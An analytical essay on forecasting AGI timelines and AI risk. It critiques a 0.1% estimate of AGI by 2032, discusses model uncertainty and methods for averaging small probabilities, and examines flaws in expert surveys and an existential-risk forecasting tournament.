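Under Bouchard's strict definition, an AGI must learn from as few examples as people do and match their reliability, originality and ability to handle new situations. An AI that did every job in the economy but needed a thousand examples where a person needs one would not count. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that AI could automate all human labour without learning as efficiently as people do.

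The definition explains only part of the gap with other forecasts. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which AI experts gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks better than a human by 2032. That standard is also demanding, yet their estimate is 250 times Bouchard's upper limit.

Bouchard's main argument is that AI learns too slowly. AlphaStar, an AI that Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even on very generous assumptions, a human professional needs about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard gave five reasons why more data and computing power can't make up the difference:

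- Another increase in one kind of training as large as the one so far would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.
- AI models can't learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text.
- Many skills, such as psychotherapy and private negotiation, leave almost no recordings to learn from.
- Most jobs keep changing, and a slow learner can't keep up.
- AI models don't generalise well beyond their training data. Bouchard's evidence was that they had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field.

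The evidence for the last point is out of date, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The five reasons also overlap, so if developers found a way to train AI on far fewer examples, it would undermine most of them at once.

### Amodei's missed date

Bouchard also pointed to failed forecasts. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This had not happened by September. Amodei later said the figure was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Bouchard replied that the prediction had been about all code, and added in November that Amodei's full remarks did not support 90% even at Anthropic. Some readers had understood the original prediction to mean Anthropic's own code.

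On that narrow reading, the prediction came true late. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei had predicted it would take at most six months, and it took at most eighteen. If he meant all the code in the world, the prediction failed regardless of Anthropic's figure.

A forecast that was late by a factor of three is a good reason to distrust Amodei's dates, but it does little to support a probability of 0.1%. In 2023, Amodei thought that something much like AGI could exist in two or three years. Tripling that wait gives 2029 to 2032, which is still within Bouchard's seven years. One late forecast doesn't justify a general correction, though. Bouchard's other example has held up better. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would take over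 radiologists' jobs by 2021, but hospitals still employ them.

### How much can happen in seven years

All this concerns current approaches to AI. Bouchard expected some new approach to succeed eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that one could go from conception to AGI within seven years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, replied by pointing to how quickly the models had advanced. In 2018, they were the subject of a paper or two, and the best AI could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on language models, and the models could pass doctoral exams and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes argued that anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have seemed absurd.

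Bouchard answered that seven years of language models had still not produced AGI, and that other developments had been slower. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and the system that made such networks famous. Bouchard also cited Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two prominent researchers with their own plans for AGI. LeCun expected to need "at least a decade and probably much more", and Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Byrnes pointed out that Sutton's figure hardly supports Bouchard, and added that the right approach might already have years of obscure work behind it, so its seven years may already have started.

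The two agreed on more than this suggests. Byrnes would not have bothered to object to a figure of "<20%", and Bouchard conceded that the claim about new approaches rested on intuition. But that concession matters a great deal for a number as small as 0.1%. The chance of AGI by this route is

P(the right idea exists in time) × P(AGI by 2032 if it does)

Byrnes suggested roughly even odds for the second probability, that a new approach could get from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. If so, the first probability must be below 0.2% for the product to be under 0.1%. Even if the second is only 1%, the first must be below 10%. Bouchard called the first "basically unknowable" and had not settled on a number for the second. That is a fair position, but it doesn't lead to a total below 0.1%.

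Davidson's elapsed-time formula gives another check. Given 69 years without AGI by 2025, a 0.1% chance of reaching it in the next seven years requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,900. That is less than half of the lowest figure Davidson thought reasonable for a serious research field, and it implies that AI researchers had about a 1.4% chance of reaching AGI in their first century. A forecaster could still justify a lower estimate by showing that AI is further from the goal than the field's age implies, but progress since 2025 suggests it is closer.

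### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument or model behind a probability is itself wrong is called model uncertainty, and the full calculation is

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound)

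If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

One in a thousand is a small allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Scientists can also calculate correctly and still get a wrong answer because their model leaves something out. The designers of a 1954 American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution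 of one form of lithium.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider near Geneva, as their main test case, but their example of a proven flaw comes from an older collider on Long Island. A safety analysis put the chance that the older collider would destroy the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to make the argument would have seen the Earth survive, even if survival had been unlikely. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion. An argument can therefore be unsound even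 when its conclusion is right, so the formula needs a separate probability for the event if the argument fails.

Some physicists have given much lower probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped analyse the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument that people have written and checked is reliable enough to justify that number by itself.

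If a forecast near 50% is flawed, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher, but if a forecast of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher and only slightly lower. Allowing for such flaws also matters much less for ordinary probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that an allowance for error that doubles 0.001% to 0.002% raises 10% only to 10.001%.

### What "95% confident" might mean

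Bouchard's two numbers fit this formula if the 95% is the chance that the argument is sound. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2032 is 0.1% if Bouchard is right about AI and 10% if not. The total is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the headline figure. The table shows the total for other assumptions.

| Chance of AGI if the argument fails | 95% sure of the argument | 99% sure | 99.9% sure |
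|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.15% |

Even if AGI is impossible when the argument holds, someone who is 95% confident in the argument can put the total chance of AGI below 0.1% only if the chance is below 2% when the argument fails. Such a low chance would be strange, because if the argument fails, present methods might be enough, or a new one could work quickly.

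Bouchard may have meant that the remaining 5% covers only slightly higher estimates, such as 0.2%, in which case the total hardly changes. Or the 95% may be the chance that Bouchard would still give less than 0.1% after hearing every counterargument. The same calculation then applies, because a coherent forecaster who sees a 5% chance of being persuaded to say 10% should already say at least 0.5%.

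The 0.1% may also have simply expressed strong conviction. Bouchard disliked inventing probabilities and compared them to rating a first date seven out of ten, which tells a friend roughly how it went. If so, the formula doesn't apply, but then nobody should use the figure to decide how much to spend on preparing for AGI.

### One in a million

In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised people who gave even smaller probabilities. An online calculator had asked users for the chance of dangerous superintelligent AI within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01%. Some users complained that this was far too high. One put the chance of merely human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

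Alexander answered with experiments on trivia questions. People who claimed only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about a true-or-false question were wrong about 5% of the time. He also noted that a million equally confident predictions, at 25 to a page, would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and the forecaster could be wrong about only one. By the same measure, Bouchard's 0.1% would mean making forty pages of claims like "no AGI within seven years" with a single error.

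The million-to-one forecaster had also implicitly dismissed every unusual route to AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that they then invent human-level AI this century. The probability of AI by that route alone is one in 10,000, a hundred times the total that the forecaster allowed.

The experiments used trivia questions, which often have surprising answers, so the 5% error rate may not carry over to forecasts about technology. But most forecasters have no track record that could show they do better, and it would take thousands of questions to usefully score probabilities this small.

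Alexander accepted that some tiny probabilities are reasonable. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and making the same prediction for each of a million ticket holders would produce hardly any mistakes.

### Why the lottery ticket is different

The lottery figure comes from counting. If ten million tickets are in the draw and one wins, each has one chance in ten million. Model uncertainty hardly changes this figure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has rigged the draw. Even if they have, a given ticket's chance is still one in ten million, because there is no reason to think that the cheat favours this ticket over any other.

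For AGI, the same failure makes a large difference. If Bouchard is wrong about how much data AI needs, or about how long new ideas take to mature, AGI by 2032 becomes far more likely. So the 0.1% estimate, unlike the lottery figure, depends on near-certainty that the argument is right.

A long record can support a tiny probability too. Alexander imagined 5,000 famous mathematical theorems that have been known for an average of 200 years without anyone overturning them. That is a million theorem-years without a failure, so the chance that someone will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year is probably around one in a million or less. But counting alternatives can mislead if they aren't equally likely. About 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency in 2016, but nobody thought Hillary Clinton's chance of winning was one in 150 million.

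Claims this strong about a technology are occasionally justified. Fusion will almost certainly not supply a tenth of the world's electricity by the end of 2028, because that would take roughly 350 one-gigawatt plants and no company has finished one. Even a major breakthrough tomorrow would leave too little time to build them. Bouchard's point about electricity is less conclusive because it applies to only one way of training AI. Developers who found a more efficient method could use it in existing data centres.

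### Rutherford, Fermi and the chain reaction

Nuclear power is the usual example of experts wrongly dismissing a technology. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and almost immediately thought of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others.

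Rutherford was broadly right about the methods known in 1933, which involved firing particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. His mistake was to treat the limits of those methods as limits on all methods. Bouchard's argument has the same weakness, since even a perfect case against scaling up language models is little evidence about whether an idea nobody has noticed yet would work.

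Enrico Fermi's forecast is harder to judge. In 1939, he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he started the first one in Chicago. Ord and Yudkowsky had used such cases to argue that experts can't tell when a technology is close. In response, the forum post *Failures in technology forecasting* cites a footnote of Ord's, in which Fermi, asked what he meant by "remote possibility", said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it.

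The post argues that Fermi's forecast might not have been bad, because he may have been well calibrated and unlucky. He did choose his words badly. A critic in the post's comments replied that this changes little, because if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public still can't tell whether AGI is near. The critic added that only a few years before building a chain reaction, Fermi had thought one was probably impossible, which means that much of the information he needed didn't exist yet.

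One case can't show whether experts are calibrated, especially when people remember it because the unlikely event happened. People rarely collect stories about experts who correctly dismissed a technology, as anyone could have dismissed the gravity control that the RAND panel forecast. Fermi's case does show the value of stopping at 10%, though. If he had said 0.1%, he would have given what happened a hundredth of the probability, with no better evidence. Rutherford's forecast can't be scored because he gave no number.

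### Averaging very small probabilities

When a forecaster combines several estimates of a small probability, the method can matter more than the estimates. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. One class contains other threats that people have taken seriously, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Estimates of their risk over fifty years range from zero to 0.056%. The weighted arithmetic mean of these estimates is 0.00539%, while the weighted geometric mean is 0.000365%, about fifteen times lower.

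For estimates of 1% and 0.0001%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.000001), or 0.01%. The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean gives very low ones much more influence, and a single zero would make the answer zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate. (Freitas-Groff averaged odds, p/(1 − p), which makes almost no difference when probabilities are this small.)

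Across all the reference classes, the fifty-year averages are 3.75% and 0.032%, more than a hundredfold difference. These figures need some caution because the summary contains mistakes. For current AI systems, it gives a geometric mean of 0.139%, which is impossible because the highest estimate in that class is 0.104%.

The ordinary average is right when the estimates describe different possibilities and only one of them is true. This is the case with model uncertainty, because the argument is either sound or unsound. The ordinary average is also right for a reference class if AI is like a threat drawn at random from the class, because the chance that a random threat causes extinction is the average of the individual threats' chances.

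The geometric mean makes more sense when several people estimate the same probability from the same evidence and tend to be wrong by some factor, such as ten times too high or ten times too low. It keeps one careless high estimate from dominating the result, but one careless low estimate can distort it almost as much. For the class of extinction threats, a sensible compromise would be to take the geometric mean of rival estimates for each threat, such as asteroids, and then the ordinary average across threats.

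Bouchard's numbers show the same difference. Giving an estimate of 0.1% a weight of 95% and an estimate of 10% a weight of 5% yields 0.6% with the ordinary average but only 0.13% with the geometric mean of odds. If the 95% is the chance that the argument is sound, 0.6% is the correct answer.

Someone who trusted Bouchard and the surveyed AI experts equally, and ignored the difference in definitions, would have to combine 0.1% with 25%. The ordinary average is about 13%, which is right for someone who thinks only one side understands AI. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8%, which suits someone who thinks both sides are misjudging the same evidence in opposite directions.

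## Surveys of AI experts whose questions and reported numbers differ

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its AI panel to predict how panelists would vote in 2030 on the pace of AI progress. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would vote for "rapid" progress and 28% for "slow" progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported these predicted vote shares as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress by 2030.

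The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. For this question, they read descriptions of three possible futures:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days.
- **Rapid.** AI rivals or surpasses the best human minds, can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and can finish years of research in days, weeks or months.

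The experts then predicted what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for AI's actual progress.

### Expected votes and the chance of winning

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used an election to illustrate the problem. If forecasters expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote in a two-candidate race, the candidate's chance of winning also depends on how far the result could fall from the forecast, so it can't be worked out from the 55% alone. If the forecast's errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning is 99% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, 84% with five, and 69% with ten.

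The panel's question has a further complication, because panelists in 2030 may disagree about what has happened. For one expert,

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and b is the share who will choose it if progress has not. Very different beliefs give the same answer of 23%:

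| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The answer equals the expert's probability only in the first row, where the panel is unanimous and right. In the other rows, the answer is too high or too low, and the survey did not collect any data that would show which row an expert had in mind.

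Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will agree that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so the percentage will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard therefore thought that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is right if answers are scored by the size of the error. The institute scored them by the squared error, which makes the best answer the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, or about 51%. Under that rule, a predicted share can be read as a probability when the event is as unmistakable as an eruption. The three scenarios are much vaguer, and the instructions told the experts that reasonable people might disagree with the descriptions.

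### One belief, several answers

In December 2025, titotal, who had earlier criticised the *AI 2027* model, separated three questions that the institute had mixed up. The report's main text described the chance that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the chance that panelists will choose "rapid". In the questionnaire, respondents estimated what percentage of panelists will choose it.

These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if that is correct, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

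0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

For the question about percentages, titotal imagined a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 11 would if it was not. (titotal's text once gives 13 instead of 11, but only 11 produces the results.) The best answer under squared error is about 20 panelists, or 35%. If the institute had scored by absolute error, the best answer would have been 11 panelists, or about 20%.

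An expert who held these views about the panel and answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 6% chance. But few people taking a long survey would do this calculation. The scenarios ran to more than three pages, and nothing at the end reminded respondents what the question was. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes.

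### Two separate complaints

Bouchard also criticized the report for leaving out the words "best match" when the experts had predicted which scenario would be the *best match*. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, "slow" would still be the best match, even if AI never did everything in the description. The 28% for "slow" therefore covers every future at or below that level of progress, and the 23% for "rapid" includes futures with more progress than the "rapid" scenario describes.

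The remaining complaint was about the choice of scenarios. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario very ambitious, partly because it included robots in some homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, although their question set a stricter standard. Without a slower option, experts might have treated large advances as the minimum.

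Murphy replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the experts would have favoured "slow" more heavily if they had found it so ambitious. Bouchard answered that people could equally have cited a high figure for "slow" as evidence that the wording did no harm. Tereick's argument is somewhat persuasive, since an expert who thought the slow scenario nearly impossible would probably not have expected 72% of panelists to choose something faster. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require a second version of the question with a slower option.

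### What the institute changed

Murphy quickly agreed to restore "best match" but at first defended calling the figures probabilities. The method, intersubjective resolution, grades a forecast by what a group of people later decide, which is useful when no official statistic can settle the question. Bouchard struggled to persuade the institute about the vote shares and asked titotal to take over. By early December, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

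The new wording matches the question but may not match the answers, because some respondents probably gave a chance, as Mathers did, and others a share. The published average mixes the two in unknown proportions, and rewording cannot separate them.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking experts to predict the panel's judgment. He argued that even someone who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can predict what everyone else will decide, and researchers can score that prediction. titotal accepted that scoring was useful but suggested also asking directly for the chance of each scenario. Asking both questions would be better, because the direct answers would show what experts believe and the predictions about the panel would show how accurate the experts are.

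In a later survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. The answers are real probabilities about the panel's verdict, but the paper describes them as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario. It reports that the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. The questionnaire also showed respondents the earlier panel's averages, including 22.3% for "rapid", which could have influenced their answers.

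The median expert in the original survey gave the rapid scenario a 10% probability. When the institute put a shortened version of the survey to its regular panel in February 2026, the median was 20%. The regular panel included fewer economists, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the median among economists was also 10% in the original survey and 20% in the shortened one. The regular panel answered later on average, so its members may have been reacting to newer AI systems.

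### What the error left intact

The mistake affected one question out of 18, although two others also asked about percentages of panelists. Karger pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The 23% was used for the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, which other answers also support. The vote shares are still some evidence against Bouchard's tiny probabilities, as Mathers argued. An expert who expects almost a quarter of the panel to see rapid progress is unlikely to think rapid progress has only a one-in-10,000 chance.

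Most other questions were about a quantity or the chance of a definite event. For example, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, a forecast that can be checked without a panel's opinion. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A 60% forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.16 if that happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The least optimistic quarter of experts gave less than 30%, which scores above 0.49 if it happens and below 0.09 if it doesn't.

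Even a clear question can include a misleading background figure. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the 4.1% in late 2024. But the experts had seen 2%, from an earlier version of the same research, so they were predicting a ninefold increase. If they were reasoning in multiples, they might have answered 37% after seeing 4.1%.

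### Every task or every job

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much a question's wording can change the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

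An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Assuming a constant annual probability from 2023, the answers about tasks imply a 76% chance by 2073, and the answers about occupations imply a 31% chance.

The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't limited to one sample. It is larger than the change in either date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164.

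Grace and colleagues did not know why the estimates for all tasks and all occupations differed by seven decades. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People had to estimate dates for several particular jobs before answering about all occupations, which may have reminded them of difficult ones. Some may also have thought about when employers would actually replace their workers, although the question was only about what machines could do. Murphy thought it debatable whether automating all tasks and automating all occupations are the same. Even if they are not, the difference between them would have to be large enough to explain the gap in the estimates.

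Grace and colleagues asked some people for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance by certain future years. People who gave probabilities tended to expect later arrival than people who named years. The published dates combine both groups' answers, so they depend partly on how many people received each version.

Question wording also affected answers about danger. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A journalist could therefore accurately report that either a majority or a minority of the surveyed researchers held this view.

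The gap between answers to different versions of the question shows roughly how much to trust a single date. Averaging the versions would not reveal what researchers believe, since many of them may have no settled date in mind. Organisers who use only one version can't measure the gap, and a narrow range of answers may only mean that everyone read the same wording.

### The forecasters' forecast about themselves

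In February 2026, the institute published its panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that this left out what the forecasters thought the result would mean. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a business interest in showing that AI cannot replace them, but its quotations from the institute's full report support part of the complaint. Many respondents wrote that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggles with geopolitics. Some also thought the test favoured AI because it compares new systems with human scores from 2024 on different questions.

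One respondent noted that with enough attempts, some AI system would pass the test by luck. If each of fifty independent entries had a 2% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Someone could therefore forecast an early date because the test is too easy to pass.

The institute's summary gave the dates correctly and mentioned that people disagreed about their significance. "Bullish" fairly describes the dates, but not what many superforecasters expected AI to be able to do. Good Judgment's post also summarizes its result loosely, calling superforecasters "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets. The superforecasters' error score was 0.40 and the AI's was 0.59, so the AI's error was almost 50% larger, which makes the superforecasters' error about a third smaller. AI has since improved. In a Metaculus comparison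 on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie.

### Do the newest answers fit together?

The institute's newest survey on AGI took place in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree AGI exists. This time the institute asked for a probability. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote gives a different standard, beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

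The post's heading gives a median forecast of 2050, but the experts gave that year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% gives the overall chances:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the heading suggests. The date is approximate because it comes from combining medians from separate answers.

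The experts also made two forecasts about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. METR put this length at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by autumn 2027, but the median expert did not give even odds of that until 2030. If it reached eight hours in mid-2030, each doubling after 2026 would take nearly three years.

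The two answers could both be right, since progress could slow down that much. But an expert who expected such an abrupt slowdown should be able to give a reason for it, and many respondents may not have compared their answers. Superforecasters were more consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling about every 15 months. METR measured an AI model at just over three hours before the survey closed. By December 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2030 looks too late.

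## The existential risk tournament and the scoring of very small probabilities

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the risks of human extinction and lesser disasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most surveys of AI experts don't reward accurate answers, but participants in this tournament could win money for accuracy and for persuading one another.

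The tournament had four stages. People forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams of superforecasters or of experts, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

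| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(The text of the write-up swaps the sizes of the two groups, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters.)

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability for 2030 is 200 times as high. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for preventing extinction.

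The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 is 1%, about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters (about 0.47%). Medians need not add up even when each person's answers do, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Many may also have chosen 1% because it is a familiar way of saying "very unlikely".

A side experiment suggests that estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on the answer format. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect one hundredth as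 large would still change their estimates by a factor of 10,000.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. A single person who held both of the superforecasters' median views could assign at most a 22.5% chance to AGI by 2070, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. By late 2026, most forecasters put that chance far higher. A superforecaster who kept the conditional estimate and changed only their forecast of when AGI will arrive would now have to put the overall risk close to 1%.

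### Paying people to predict one another

The tournament, held in 2022, could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested on shorter-term questions in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In the original method, organisers divide good forecasters into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. In the tournament, people gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

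The idea is that a forecaster who expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same. But forecasters can also agree without doing any work. If three forecasters win a prize for giving the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century, they can all answer zero and win. Karger, Monrad and colleagues showed that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research, and if everyone who does the research arrives at the same answer.

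The second condition is doubtful for AI extinction, since experts' and superforecasters' estimates still differed by a factor of eight after months of research. A person with unusual knowledge also has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when the knowledge comes from an obscure article, but not when it is an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

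In the 2021 experiment, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real events, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it makes forecasts about 2100 accurate, because forecasters lose no money for a mistake they all make.

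In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence that the best forecasters are the least worried, because superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them know. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

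### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussions hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

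Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups also differed from the start, since 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

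Better discussion probably wouldn't have brought the forecasters to agreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a follow-up with 22 people, chosen for their disagreement. The concerned group gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged. The institute then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might settle the disagreement. On average, the best question would narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only one point.

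The follow-up did show where the two groups disagree. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. If the annual risk were constant, a 30% chance over a thousand years would mean nearly 3% by 2100. The sceptics' 0.1% estimate covers a narrower set of outcomes, but they evidently also expect most of the danger to come much later.

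### How many questions it takes

Waiting to see what happens would be a slow way to decide who was right. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The difference is about 0.0001, which would be too small to notice among the ordinary errors in any forecaster's record.

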